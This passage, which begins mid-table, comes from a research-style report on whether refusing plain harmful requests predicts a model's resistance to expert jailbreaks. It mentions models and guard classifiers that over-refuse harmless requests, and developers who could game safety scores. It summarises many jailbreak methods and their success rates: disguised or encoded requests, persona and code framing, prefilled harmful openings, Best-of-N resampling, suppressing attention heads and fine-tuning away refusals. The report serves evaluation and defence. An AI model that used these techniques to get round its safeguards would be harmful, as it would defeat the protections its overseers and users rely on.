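| Resisting text found by automated search | −0.28 |
| Not just agreeing with the user | −0.67 |

For comparison, scores on the mathematics sections of the SAT and ACT, two American university entrance exams, correlate at about 0.82. Ren and colleagues concluded that scores on around half of the safety benchmarks largely tracked capability, so a developer could present a more capable model as a safer one. Jailbreak tests were not in that half, and more capable models were, if anything, slightly worse at resisting jailbreaks.

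Later tests also found weak correlations, though not always negative ones. Wang and colleagues measured a correlation of 0.08 between capability and jailbreak resistance in 21 models, and 0.34 in an expanded group of 41. The difference could easily be due to chance. *PropensityBench* (2025), which tests whether models choose to use dangerous capabilities, reports a correlation of about 0.10 between safety and ratings on LMArena, a site where people vote on models' answers.

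Researchers can estimate how much a shared cause matters with a partial correlation, the kind of adjustment that Wang and colleagues made for general knowledge. Let *x* be safety on plain requests, *y* safety under attack and *z* capability. Then

partial correlation = (*r*xy − *r*xz × *r*yz) / √[(1 − *r*xz²)(1 − *r*yz²)].

If the two safety scores correlate at 0.6 with each other, and at 0.7 and 0.6 with capability, controlling for capability would reduce the correlation between them by nearly half, to a partial correlation of (0.6 − 0.42)/√(0.51 × 0.64), or about 0.32.

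The adjustment looks much smaller with measured figures. In Wang and colleagues' data, capability correlated at −0.32 with refusing openly harmful requests (which could be chance) and at 0.08 with resisting jailbreaks. Adjusting for capability with these values would raise an observed correlation of 0.6 between the two kinds of test to about 0.66. Capability therefore seems unlikely to create a strong false link between them, at least for scripted attacks.

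The developer may matter more. Among the more capable models in the larger group, jailbreak safety scores ranged from 0.45 to 0.99, and models from different companies differed considerably even after adjusting for capability. Some companies may put more work than others into both refusal training and jailbreak resistance. The plain-request score would then predict the attack result even if refusing plain requests did not itself make a model more resistant to jailbreaks. That prediction would hold as long as companies kept doing both kinds of work together, but it would fail if a company trained hard against plain requests alone, perhaps because customers look at that score.

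Some models may also do well on both tests because they refuse too much. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that models scoring well on two lists of harmful requests tended to do badly on OR-Bench-Hard, which contains harmless requests that look harmful (correlations from −0.67 to −0.77). But over-refusal probably doesn't explain the link between AgentHarm and jailbreak resistance, because Wang and colleagues found almost no correlation between safety on AgentHarm and refusal of harmless requests.

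The way answers are scored is another possible shared cause. When Fonseca Rivera and colleagues grouped eight benchmarks by how similarly they ranked models, AdvBench, a list of harmful requests, fell into a group with a health benchmark instead of with the other lists of harmful requests. These were the only two benchmarks that scored answers by matching fixed phrases. The researchers interpret the group as reflecting a separate ability to handle harm in context, but some of the similarity may come from the scoring method.

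### When attack success rates can be compared

All these formulas require the scores within each test to be comparable. Chouldechova and colleagues argue that attack success rates often aren't. They liken the problem to a medical trial that compares two-year survival under a new treatment with three-year survival under the old one. The difference between those rates doesn't show which treatment is better.

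In their account, a rate estimates an underlying probability, which testers need to define before comparing rates. This definition, called a threat model, specifies what counts as success, which harmful goals the attacker has, and what resources and access the attacker gets. Testers can meaningfully compare two rates if the underlying probabilities are comparable and the tests measure them accurately.

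Counting harmful answers can lead to a different conclusion than counting requests that get at least one harmful answer. In an experiment with Llama 2 chat models, researchers sent 100 harmful requests under 49 different randomness settings and collected 49 answers to each request under each setting. The share of answers that were harmful stayed near 20%, except at the highest levels of randomness, but the share of requests with at least one harmful answer in 49 rose as randomness increased.

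Poorly chosen requests can also hide a link. Chouldechova and colleagues reviewed ten supposedly harmful requests about political activities from another study. They judged that answering one would clearly break OpenAI's policy, seven were borderline, and two were clearly acceptable. Borderline requests matter most when failure rates are close to zero. A model that fails on 0.5% of 1,200 requests has only six failures, so a few borderline requests could decide its rank. Stewart and Botter found a related problem in HarmBench, where models from different developers scored differently on some requests despite having the same overall tendency to refuse.

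Differences between judges can be larger than differences between models. Beyer and colleagues had two common judges score more than five million answers, and the attack success rates based on their scores differed by up to 24% for particular models and 25% for particular attacks. The success rate of the same automated attack on the same Llama model also ranged from 71% to 85%, depending on technical choices such as how the researchers formatted the conversation.

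Chouldechova and colleagues recommend that testers define what they are measuring, compare only matching quantities, check that the requests are harmful, and report the judge's error rates separately for each model and attack. If those error rates differ, testers should correct for them. Beyer and colleagues add that testers comparing attacks should fix either the attacker's budget or the success rate.

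These requirements still allow some comparisons between unequal tests. If one model faced more attempts than another and still complied with fewer of the same requests, the extra attempts can't explain its better result. The plain test and the expert test can also use different threat models, because a correlation only compares models within each test. For example, every model could face one attempt per request in the plain test and 400 adaptive attempts per request in the expert test. The correlation becomes hard to interpret when one model faces 400 adaptive attempts and another faces 40.

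### A study that could settle the question

A convincing study would put the same harmful requests to every model, first plainly and then under expert attack, with the same safeguards switched on both times. One judge would score all the answers, and people would check a sample from each model under each test. To raise the reliability of the plain test from 0.3 to 0.8, the researchers would need about 11,000 answers per model instead of 1,200. Some could be repeated answers to the same request, which would also help detect failures too rare to show up in one answer. But repetition adds little if all of a model's failures come from the same few requests, so the study would also need more requests.

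In the expert attacks, every model would get the same number of attempts and hours from equally skilled people with the same tools. The prompts would differ because experts adapt to each model. Experts improve with practice, so the researchers should randomise the order in which each team attacks the models. Otherwise the models attacked last would look weaker than they are.

The study would need about 30 models for an 80% chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.5. With that many, an observed correlation of 0.5 would have a 95% interval from about 0.17 to 0.73. With 100 models, the interval would narrow to about 0.34 to 0.63. Several models from one company would provide less evidence than the same number from different companies. Expert time is the main obstacle. If each model received 74 hours of attack, as Fable 5.1 did from Trajectory Labs, 30 models would take 2,220 hours, or more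 than a year of one person's full-time work.

Many of the models should come from the group that refuses at least 99% of plain requests, because the ranking of these models is in doubt. The researchers could run both tests twice on each model to measure reliability. If the correlation within this group rose substantially as they added plain requests, that would mean noise had been hiding a link. If it stayed low even though each test ranked the models nearly the same way both times, plain requests would poorly predict which leading model best withstands expert attack.

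## Why might a model refuse simple requests and still give way to an expert?

A plain-request test measures a model's average failure rate on a fixed list of prompts, but an attacker needs only one prompt that works. Refusal training can bring that average close to zero and still leave many prompts that work. Researchers have several explanations for this, and each implies a different correlation between plain-request results and attack results.

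### Averages and maximums

Let *f*(*x*) be the chance that a model gives a harmful answer to prompt *x*. A test with *n* plain requests estimates

average = [*f*(*x*₁) + *f*(*x*₂) + … + *f*(*x*ₙ)] / *n*.

An attacker who wants help with one task can choose from a much larger set, which includes every wording, disguise and conversation that the attacker has the skill and time to find. The best result available is

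maximum = the largest *f*(*x*) in that set.

Suppose there are 1,000 ways to ask for the same harmful help. Model P has a 1% chance of answering each one. Model Q always answers ten of them and never the other 990. Both answer 1% of the requests on average, but the best prompt against P works one time in 100, while the best prompt against Q works every time. An attacker trying prompts at random would need about 100 tries for a first success against P and about 91 against Q. The next success would take about another 100 tries against P but only one against Q, because the attacker could reuse the prompt. If the ten prompts that work on Q are all disguised, Q would have a 0% failure rate on a test of plain requests and would rank as safer than P.

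Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023), in *Jailbroken*, found a similar pattern in real models. They took 32 requests from OpenAI's and Anthropic's red-teaming. When asked plainly, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 Turbo each answered one of them, and Claude v1.3 answered none. The researchers then tried 28 attacks, which had an average success rate of about 32% against GPT-4 and 17% against Claude. But for every request, at least one attack worked on each of the three models. They also collected 317 requests that both GPT-4 and Claude refused when asked plainly. At least one of the three best attacks succeeded on 96% of these against GPT-4 and 99% against Claude.

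When the maximum attack success rate is 100% for every model, scores on plain requests can't predict which models will do better under attack. The two results can correlate only if attackers have so little time or skill that some models resist them.

### Reasons to expect a link

A model may use some of the same internal components to refuse plain requests and to resist attacks. Chu, Sun and Weng (2026), in *From Detection to Refusal*, compared pairs of prompts that differed by a single word, one harmful and one harmless. In six small open-weight models, they identified components that responded to the harmful word and others that pushed the answer towards a refusal. Disabling the detecting components weakened the refusing ones. Amplifying the whole pathway raised the average share of safe answers under an automated attack from 43.2% to 69.7% and lowered accuracy on ordinary tasks by 1.7%.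 If models differ in the strength of this pathway, those that refuse plain requests more reliably should also resist attacks better.

If the link between refusing simple requests and resisting expert attacks comes instead from companies investing in both refusal training and jailbreak resistance, the correlation should be stronger between companies than among models from the same company. Cisco's results for GPT-5.4 and its Mini and Nano versions fit this prediction, since the version that did best on single prompts did worst against multi-turn attacks. However, three models are very little evidence.

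Several studies find that models still register harm internally when an attack succeeds. In *HARC*, Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured two signals in models' internal activity, one that normally accompanies harmful requests and one that normally accompanies refusals. In Llama 3.1 8B, an attack that gave the model a persona suppressed the refusal signal but left the harm signal in place. An attack that reworded the request suppressed the harm signal instead, and one that disguised the request as computer code suppressed both. Once the model had committed to a harmful answer and begun writing it, both signals came back strongly under the persona and rewording attacks, but only weakly under the code attack. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) also reports that the internal harm signal becomes clearer as a harmful answer gets longer.

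Yin, Han and Li (2026), in *Robust Harmful Features Under Jailbreak Attacks*, studied only cases where a model refused the plain request but answered the disguised one. From about 10,000 attack samples, they found 378 such cases for Llama 2 and 176 for Llama 3. The attacks suppressed one group of attention heads, the components that carry information between words, while another group stayed active or became more active. Artificially suppressing eight heads in Llama 3 raised its rate of harmful answers from about zero to 95%. Yin and colleagues also built a detector that reads a model's internal activity and needs no extra training. Over ten datasets, it identified harmful requests better than the model's own refusals did, for all seven models compared.

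However, a detector can catch more harmful requests simply by raising more false alarms. *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Models Own Behaviour* (2026) compares internal monitors with the models' own behaviour at the same false alarm rate and finds no advantage. Each of three models answered between 366 and 568 harmful requests that used persuasion and that both an internal monitor and a separate safety classifier missed. So the harm signal probably survives some kinds of attack but not others.

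If that is right, scores on plain requests should predict resistance better when an attack leaves the harm signal intact. Nobody appears to have tested this across many models, but Chua and colleagues provide some indirect support. They trained models so that the harm and refusal signals would rise together. On Llama 3.1 8B, this cut the rewording attack's success rate from 47% to 6%, but the code attack's rate fell only from 35% to 29%. They didn't test attackers who knew about the defence.

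### What refusal training leaves out

Wei and colleagues propose two reasons why refusal training fails under attack, the first of which they call competing objectives. Developers train a model to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and be safe, and an attacker can write a prompt that makes refusal conflict with the first two aims. In one test, GPT-4 answered 25% of the harmful requests when instructions constrained the form of its answer. It answered none when those instructions were reversed, so the effect came from what the instructions required and not merely from the extra text.

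A plain request creates no such conflict between objectives, so testing with plain requests doesn't show how a model would resolve one. Two models could therefore refuse plain requests equally often and differ widely under attack, depending on how strongly their training favours following instructions. If competing objectives explain the failures under attack, their correlation with failures on plain requests should be weak, especially among models that refuse nearly everything.

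The other reason is mismatched generalisation, meaning that a model can handle kinds of input that its safety training never covered. GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 did equally well on the 32 plain requests. When the researchers encoded the requests, GPT-4 understood and answered about a third, while GPT-3.5 Turbo was safer only because it usually failed to understand them. Shida, Imai and Kansa (2026) report in *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* that a single disguise worked on one of seven categories of harm in one open-weight model, while combined disguises worked on five.

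Mismatched generalisation predicts that more capable models will be easier to attack than less capable ones with the same plain-request score, unless their safety training has kept pace. Consistent with this, Chua and colleagues' code attack succeeded on 35% of requests to the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 and 69% of requests to the 70-billion version. But across models from many developers, Ren and colleagues found only a modest tendency for more capable models to resist jailbreaks less well, and Wang and colleagues found almost none. Some developers have probably extended safety training enough to offset the effect, at least for familiar disguises.

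### Refusals that depend on the first few words

In many models, refusal training mostly changes how an answer begins. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, explain this by splitting the probability of a harmful answer into two parts:

P(harmful answer) = P(harmful opening) × P(harmful continuation, given that opening).

Training can make harmful answers rare by lowering either the chance that a model begins one or the chance that it continues after beginning. Suppose one model has a 0.1% chance of beginning a harmful answer and a 90% chance of then continuing, while another has a 3% chance of each. Both give a harmful answer to 0.09% of plain requests, so an ordinary test using such requests could not tell them apart. If an attacker gets past the opening, the chance of a harmful answer rises to 90% for the first model and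 3% for the second.

Qi and colleagues found that Llama 2 began 96.1% of its answers to harmful requests with one of two stock refusal phrases. They also compared it with its base model, which had received no safety training. The probabilities the two models gave to tokens (words or parts of words) differed most for the first few tokens of an answer and much less for later ones. The opening made a large difference even without safety training. The base model gave harmful answers to 68.6% of requests, but to between 2.1% and 16.4% when the researchers started its answers with a refusal phrase. *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026) reports a similar effect in a newer model. Among answers that didn't refuse, the share that were harmful ranged from 0% (of only seven answers) to 89%, depending on the opening words.

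The researchers then trained Llama 2 further on 256 examples of answers that start harmfully and turn into refusals. The original model already rarely failed on plain requests, so a plain-request test could show little improvement. The table shows how often each version gave harmful answers under attack.

| Attack on Llama 2 | Original | After further training |
|---|---|---|
| First 5 tokens of a harmful answer supplied | 42.1% | 2.8% |
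| First 40 tokens supplied | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| Text found by automated search | 36.5% | 18.4% |
| Altered randomness settings | 54.9% | 11.3% |

The experiment supports the explanation's prediction that plain-request scores will fail to show large differences between models whose training reaches different depths. It also suggests that the correlation depends on which models researchers compare. If all developers used similar training, depth would vary less and have less effect on the ranking. Depth does vary between methods. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports that, well beyond the opening words, a newer method suppressed harmful text about three times as strongly as a standard one.

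Shallow refusal can't be the whole explanation, because the further training only halved the success rate of the automated search.

### Training on familiar prompts

Developers can also improve a model's score on plain requests by training it on prompts that resemble the test. Golchin and Wetter (2026) argue in *Intent Laundering* that public lists of harmful requests rely on alarming words that real attackers would avoid. When they rewrote the requests without those words, while trying to preserve the intent, the average failure rate of ten models on AdvBench rose from 3.86% to 87.54%. For HarmBench requests, the average was 10.55% before the rewriting and 79.10% after it. Some rewritten requests may have become less harmful than the originals, which would exaggerate the increase, but that probably doesn't explain all of such a large rise.

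AdvBench also covers far fewer than 520 kinds of request, because more than 45% of its 520 requests are nearly identical to another one on the list by Golchin and Wetter's measure.

Narrow training can even make a model worse at refusing harmful requests that the training doesn't cover. *PsychoSafe* (2026) describes a model trained to refuse in a psychologically informed way. It did well on the kind of prompt used in training, but its refusal rate on a different set of unsafe requests fell from 59% before the training to 17% after it.

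Guard models (safety classifiers built from language models) may have the same problem. Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, tested them on about 1,300 prompts from public datasets and 145 new ones. The table gives the share of prompts each guard classified correctly and the share of harmless prompts it allowed.

| Guard model | Public prompts | New prompts | Harmless prompts allowed |
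|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 91.0% | 33.8% | 91.2% |
| WildGuard 7B | 87.1% | 41.5% | 91.8% |
| Granite Guardian 3.3 8B | 84.8% | 46.9% | 88.0% |
| ShieldGemma 2B | 66.2% | 27.6% | 94.3% |
| Nemotron Safety 8B | 64.8% | 24.1% | 89.8% |
| LlamaGuard 3 1B | 60.9% | 51.0% | 64.1% |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 57.5% | 29.7% | 95.9% |
| Granite Guardian 3.2 5B | 56.2% | 49.7% | 65.7% |
| LlamaGuard 3 8B | 51.1% | 24.8% | 97.3% |

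All nine guards did worse on the new prompts, and the one that scored best on the public prompts dropped the most. The rank correlation between scores on the two sets is only 0.10. Young suggests that the guards may have seen the public prompts in training, which would explain both the lower scores and the change in ranking.

As the last column suggests, the reshuffling may also reflect some guards' tendency to block too much. A guard should block 135 of the 145 new prompts, so one that blocks too much will score well on them. The two guards with the best scores on new prompts also blocked more than a third of harmless prompts. Across all nine guards, the rank correlation between scores on new prompts and the tendency to block harmless ones is 0.72. The public set included hundreds of harmless prompts, so it penalised this tendency much more heavily. Young also wrote the new prompts himself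 and chose styles that he expected to succeed. The results are good evidence that public scores overstate how well guards handle unfamiliar attacks, but weaker evidence that those scores don't help identify the best guard.

If familiarity with public prompts is a major cause of the gap, simple requests that developers have never seen should predict attack results better than public ones do. A developer or outside tester could check this with little effort by keeping a private list of requests of similar difficulty and comparing how well each list predicts attack results.

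Classifiers that protect only some subjects can also weaken the link. A plain-request score averages over many topics, while an expert may attack a guarded topic or deliberately avoid it. The correlation of 0.87 between topics in the MLCommons data comes from open-weight models, so it doesn't show how well plain requests would identify the weak topics of a product with a classifier on only one or two subjects.

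### Training models to treat disguised and plain requests alike

Some researchers have tried to close the gap directly. In consistency training, a model learns to respond to a disguised request as it would to the same request asked plainly. Han, Fujimoto and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation*, start with two copies of a model. One copy stays fixed, while the other writes an answer to the disguised request. For each token of that answer, the method calculates

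difference = log P(token | disguised request, copy in training) − log P(token | plain request, fixed copy).

Both probabilities also depend on the part of the answer already written. Training reduces the average difference, so the trained copy becomes less likely to give answers that the fixed copy would be unlikely to give to the plain request. If the fixed copy would have refused, the trained copy learns to refuse too. An older version of consistency training instead has the model imitate answers written in advance.

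Han and colleagues trained three small open-weight models on 100 harmful requests and tested them on 100 others. Before training, fixed disguises worked on 32% to 38% of requests, and an attacker model that had practised against each target succeeded on 97% on average. After training, fixed disguises worked on at most 1%, and the attacker model's success rate was also close to zero.

The older method did almost as well against fixed disguises, but not always against the adaptive attacker. Qwen3 4B, trained with the older method, resisted every fixed disguise but failed on about 12% of requests under adaptive attack. Qwen3 8B, trained the same way, did worse against fixed disguises but better against the adaptive attacker, failing on about 4% of requests in both tests.

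Successful consistency training should strengthen the correlation between plain-request scores and attack results, because it teaches a model to treat a disguised request as it would the plain version. If the model answers a harmful plain request, it would learn to answer the disguised version too. So far the evidence covers small models and one automated attacker. Human experts might find disguises unlike any in the training data.

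### When users can retrain the model

Refusing simple requests is much weaker evidence that an open-weight model will resist an expert, because anyone who downloads it can change the model as well as the prompt. Qi and colleagues retrained Llama 2 on 100 harmful examples, and its rate of harmful answers rose from 1.5% to 87.9% after only six training steps. Chua and colleagues also found that retraining on about 160 harmful examples undid their own defence against jailbreaks.

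Users can also weaken refusals by accident through ordinary training. Training on summarising conversations raised the failure rate on harmful requests from 1.5% to 23.4% for Llama 2 but only from 1.8% to 2.0% for Google's Gemma, a difference that their original rates did not predict.

A company that retrains models for customers on its own servers can limit the damage to their safety. When Qi and colleagues restricted how far training on harmful examples could shift the first few tokens of Llama 2's responses, the model's failure rate afterward was 4.6% instead of 88.9%. People who have downloaded the weights can leave out the restriction.

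For these users, the attacker's maximum is the most help they can get from any prompt on any version of the model they can make. If retraining removes most refusals from every model, the remaining differences will depend mainly on what the models know and can do, and plain-request scores should barely correlate with that maximum. Those scores still describe the model as released, which matters for people who use it unchanged.

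## Can rare failures be used to forecast what many attempts would achieve?

Rare failures can be used to forecast what many attempts would achieve, as long as the attacker keeps making the same kind of attempt. Researchers have used 100 to 1,000 tries at each harmful request to forecast the results of ten or a hundred times as many, sometimes to within a few percentage points. These forecasts need data on individual requests, because the same average failure rate can lead to very different outcomes. They become unreliable when the attacker switches to a method that the earlier tries didn't include, as experts routinely do.

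### Why the average failure rate isn't enough

Rare failures are a plausible basis for a forecast because models sometimes answer a plain request that they usually refuse. When Nguyen and colleagues repeatedly sent Llama 2 the same plain requests, they estimated from an informal reading of the answers that about 42% of the requests had received a harmful answer at least once.

A request counts as broken once one try has produced a harmful answer. If tries are independent and each has the same chance *p* of success, the chance that *n* tries break a request is again 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. But *p* varies between requests. A common way to describe this variation is the Beta distribution, a family of curves for quantities between 0 and 1 with two parameters, *a* and *b*, and mean *a*/(*a* + *b*). The table shows the share of requests broken in three invented sets, each with an average failure rate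 of 1% per try.

| Tries per request | Every request at 1% | Beta(1, 99) | Beta(0.1, 9.9) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| 10 | 9.6% | 9.2% | 7.0% |
| 100 | 63.4% | 50.3% | 21.7% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 91.0% | 37.3% |
| 10,000 | nearly 100% | 99.0% | 50.2% |

In the last column, about 6% of the requests have a failure chance above 5% per try, and these account for most of the average. Half have a chance below one in 10,000, and a third below one in a million. A tester who tried every request once would expect a 1% failure rate in all three sets, so the average rate alone can't forecast the outcome of many attempts, however precisely the tester measures it.

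### Where the power law comes from

The last two columns follow from a short calculation. A request with chance *p* survives *n* tries with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. Averaging this over a Beta distribution gives the share of requests still unbroken:

unbroken share = ∫ (1 − *p*)^*n* × *p*^(*a*−1) (1 − *p*)^(*b*−1) d*p* / B(*a*, *b*) = Γ(*a* + *b*) Γ(*b* + *n*) / [Γ(*b*) Γ(*a* + *b* + *n*)].

Here the integral runs from 0 to 1, B(*a*, *b*) is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1, and Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to numbers that aren't whole. When *n* is large, Γ(*b* + *n*)/Γ(*a* + *b* + *n*) is close to *n*^−*a*, so

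unbroken share ≈ *C* × *n*^−*a*, where *C* = Γ(*a* + *b*)/Γ(*b*).

This is a power law, and it falls much more slowly than the curve for any single request. In the third set, *C* is about 1.25 and *a* is 0.1, which leaves about 63% of requests unbroken after 1,000 tries. Halving that share would take 1,024 (2^10) times as many tries. If every request had a 1% chance of being broken on each try, 69 more tries would halve it.

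The requests that have not yet succeeded after *n* tries are mostly those with a chance of success below about 1/*n* per try. The success rate at large *n* therefore depends on how many requests have tiny chances of success, and these requests contribute almost nothing to the average single-try success rate.

Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024), in *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, found a similar pattern in real models. They took 159 plain requests from HarmBench and sent each one to eight text models up to 10,000 times, with random surface changes to the wording each time. The changes ignored the model's replies, so this was a scripted attack repeated many times. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had answered 0.6% of the requests when asked once without changes, and Gemini 1.5 Pro none. After 10,000 altered tries the attack had broken 78% of the requests against Claude and 50% against Gemini. For most of the models,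 the results roughly followed

−log(broken share) = *c* × *n*^−*d*,

with *c* and *d* fitted separately for each model. When nearly all requests are broken, −log(broken share) is almost equal to the unbroken share, so this is the same power law in another form.

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues explained the pattern in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025). Using the data from Hughes and colleagues, they confirmed that each individual request followed the fast exponential curve. They then proved that, under mild conditions, the average follows a power law with exponent *d* if and only if the density of requests near *p* = 0 is proportional to *p*^(*d*−1). The Beta distribution meets this condition.

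Their account also explains why Llama 3 8B was an exception, with its share of broken requests rising faster than any power law allows. Every request broke within the budget, so there were no very hard ones to slow the rise. The attempts in these data weren't fully independent, since Hughes and colleagues sent them in batches of 60 and stopped at the first success. Schaeffer and colleagues regard this as a minor correction, though they suspect it explains why two ways of estimating the exponent disagreed more on these data than on mathematics problems.

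### Forecasts checked against larger attacks

Hughes and colleagues tested the curve's forecasts by fitting it to the first 1,000 tries and comparing its prediction for 10,000 with the actual result. The average error was 4.4 percentage points for text. In similar tests that ran to 7,200 tries, the error was 6.3 points for requests shown as images and 2.5 points for spoken ones. The forecasts were consistently too low for the models that ended up with the highest success rates.

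A later method needs fewer tries. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, make 100 attempts at each request and count the successes. They choose the Beta distribution that makes those counts most likely, then start from the share already broken and extend the power law:

unbroken share after *N* tries ≈ unbroken share after *n* tries × (*n*/*N*)^*a*.

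In the Beta(0.1, 9.9) example, 78.3% of requests produce no failures in 100 tries. Multiplying that share by (100/1,000)^0.1 gives an estimate of 62.2% for 1,000 tries, close to the exact 62.7%. On real attacks, Feng and colleagues used 100 tries to forecast the result of 1,000, with an average error of 1.66 points according to their abstract, or 1.25 according to their introduction. The simpler method they compared it with had an error of 12.04 points.

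They also found that the better of two attacks can depend on the number of attempts. Against GPT-4.1 mini, random changes to the wording succeeded on fewer requests than a competing attack after one attempt, but on more after 15. A ranking based on one attempt would therefore have been wrong for an attacker who makes 15.

These forecasts assume that requests that haven't succeeded yet eventually could. After 100 failed tries, a request with no chance of success looks the same as one with a one-in-a-million chance. If many requests have no chance, the real curve will level off while the forecast keeps rising. Schaeffer and colleagues recommend fitting the whole distribution of success rates, including the number of requests with no successes, instead of drawing a line through the averages. In simulations where they knew the true exponent, this cut the relative error in estimating it by about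 a factor of ten.

The attempts must also be capable of giving different results. *Depth, Not Breadth* makes this point about a standard formula for reusing stored attempts. If *k* of *m* stored tries succeeded, the chance that a random selection of *n* of them contains at least one success is

1 − C(*m* − *k*, *n*)/C(*m*, *n*),

where C counts the possible selections. With one success in 100 tries, a selection of 50 has a 50% chance of including it. As *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) explains, this is always a true statement about the stored tries, but it describes an attacker's prospects only if the tries really differ. If the attacker sends identical text and both the model and its safeguards respond the same way every time, 1,000 tries are worth no more than one.

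### A model in which the exponent drifts

Biroli (2026), in *Escaping Alignment*, argues that the power law is only an approximation. His "trap model" borrows from the physics of glass, where particles sit in valleys and occasionally jump out. A refusal corresponds to staying in a valley, and a harmful answer to getting over the barrier around it. The chance that an answer is harmful is

*p* = exp(−base barrier − extra barrier/*T*),

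with an upper limit of 1. The base barrier belongs to the request, the extra barrier changes each time the attacker alters the request, and *T* is the randomness setting of the model's output. Five numbers describe a model: the mean and spread of the base barriers, the mean and spread of a parameter that governs the extra barriers, and the correlation between the two.

In this model, the success rates of different requests roughly follow a log-normal distribution, meaning their logarithms follow a bell curve. Very hard requests are then rarer than under a Beta distribution, so the share of requests still unbroken falls with an exponent that grows with the number of tries instead of staying fixed. Biroli measured an exponent of about 0.1 after two tries and above 2 after several hundred.

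He fitted the five numbers to results from at most 100 altered versions of each of 400 AdvBench requests, then ran a separate attack with 10,000 versions. On two Qwen models, his forecasts of the share of requests left unbroken were typically off by a factor of about 1.2, compared with about 1.7 and 1.9 for the Beta method of Feng and colleagues. On the smaller Qwen model, the two methods did equally well up to about 300 tries.

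This is good evidence about the shape of the curve, but it doesn't show that the forecast saves effort. The fit used 300 answers to each of the 100 versions, or 30,000 answers per request, while the attack being forecast used only 10,000. Most of the experiments altered requests by adding noise inside the model, which a user of a commercial chatbot can't do. Biroli did find the same structure when he changed the text instead. He adjusted the noise until the typical success rate was between 1% and 5% per try, so the experiments don't test forecasts for models that fail much more rarely.

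Biroli's fitted values give an example of why the spread in difficulty matters. In that setup, a typical request succeeded slightly more often against Llama 3.1 8B (about 6% of tries) than against Qwen2.5 3B (about 5%), but difficulty varied much more across requests for Llama. By the fitted values, between 1% and 2% of requests would fail on all 1,000 tries against Llama, and almost none would against Qwen.

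Biroli also explains why some researchers have seen the power law change to a sudden exponential fall. Once every request in the list except the hardest has succeeded, the curve describes only that request, and the curve for a single request is exponential. In his data, the change came later when he used more requests, as this explanation predicts.

Mistakes by the judge are a bigger threat to forecasts from rare failures. If a judge wrongly flags one harmless answer in 1,000, then about 63% of requests will get at least one false flag in 1,000 tries, even if the model never fails. On the same set of answers, one of Biroli's judges flagged 4.4% as harmful and the other 0.3%. When people checked a sample without knowing the verdicts, they agreed with 14% of the first judge's flags and 79% of the second's. The trap model forecast later verdicts well with either judge, so a forecast that matches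 later verdicts may still be predicting false alarms. Hughes and colleagues avoided much of this problem by checking every flagged answer by hand.

### Forecasting the most dangerous of many requests

So far the attacker has repeated a fixed list of requests. But when a company has millions of users, they will phrase the same harmful request in many ways, and one phrasing may work far better than the rest. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) try to forecast how dangerous the most effective phrasing will be before anyone has found it.

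They measure the chance that each phrasing produces the harmful output, even when the model normally refuses, and look at how the highest chances grow as the number of phrasings increases. Their method transforms each chance into a score,

score = −log(−log *p*),

and fits a straight line between the ten highest scores and the logarithm of how rare each one is. Extending the line gives the highest chance to expect among many more phrasings. In practice, each tenfold increase in the number of phrasings multiplies −log *p* by the same factor. Suppose the best of 100 phrasings typically works one time in a million, and the best of 1,000 one time in 10,000. The exponent has gone from 6 to 4, a factor of two-thirds. The forecast for the best of 10,000 is then 10^−2.67, or about 0.2%, and for the best of 100,000 it is 10^−1.78, or about 1.7%.

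To test the method, Jones and colleagues had a language model write 100,000 phrasings of requests about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They tested these on two Claude models and on versions of those models without safety training. From samples of 100 to 1,000 phrasings, they forecast the highest chance of failure for any single phrasing in sets of 10,000 to 90,000.

The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true chance 72% of the time. They were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a method that assumed a log-normal distribution. This difference matters because low forecasts give false reassurance. But the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If both figures describe the same set of forecasts, those outside the factor of ten missed by an average of at least 3.5 orders of magnitude. The true chances were mostly tiny,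 so even errors of that size could be small in percentage points.

Most of these tests measured the chance of one exact sentence, which takes little compute to calculate from the model's internal probabilities but leaves out other ways of giving the same information. In a smaller test, Jones and colleagues sampled whole answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked whether each contained a key word. The average error fell to 0.17 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 1.5. They also predicted whether any phrasing would work more than half the time, and were correct in 75% of cases. A key word can appear in a harmless answer, so this measure of harm is still rough.

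The method assumes that the later phrasings come from the same source as the earlier ones. Jones and colleagues tested only attackers who don't adapt, and they note that real attackers may adjust their requests to suit the model.

### What hidden probabilities say about attacks

A tester with access to a model's internal probabilities can look for rare failures without waiting for them to happen. *Refusal Is Not Robustness* does this for four open models that had all refused the same 100 plain requests from JailbreakBench.

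For each request, the researchers built a tree of possible answers. At every step they kept at most the two most likely tokens, and they stopped after eight tokens, so a tree had no more than 256 endings. A language model judged which endings were harmful, and the researchers added up the probabilities of the harmful ones. They treated the discarded branches as unknown, so the hidden probability of harm covers only the answers within the tree.

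They then repeated the measurement with each request in 18 scripted disguises and took the highest value for each request. They also sampled 100 full answers to each disguised version of 30 requests, and a separate judge scored the answers.

| Model | Hidden probability, plain | Highest hidden probability, 18 disguises | Requests broken by at least one disguise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.002 | 0.144 | 76.7% |
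| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.004 | 0.906 | 100% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.004 | 0.907 | 100% |
| Mistral 7B | 0.211 | 0.782 | 100% |

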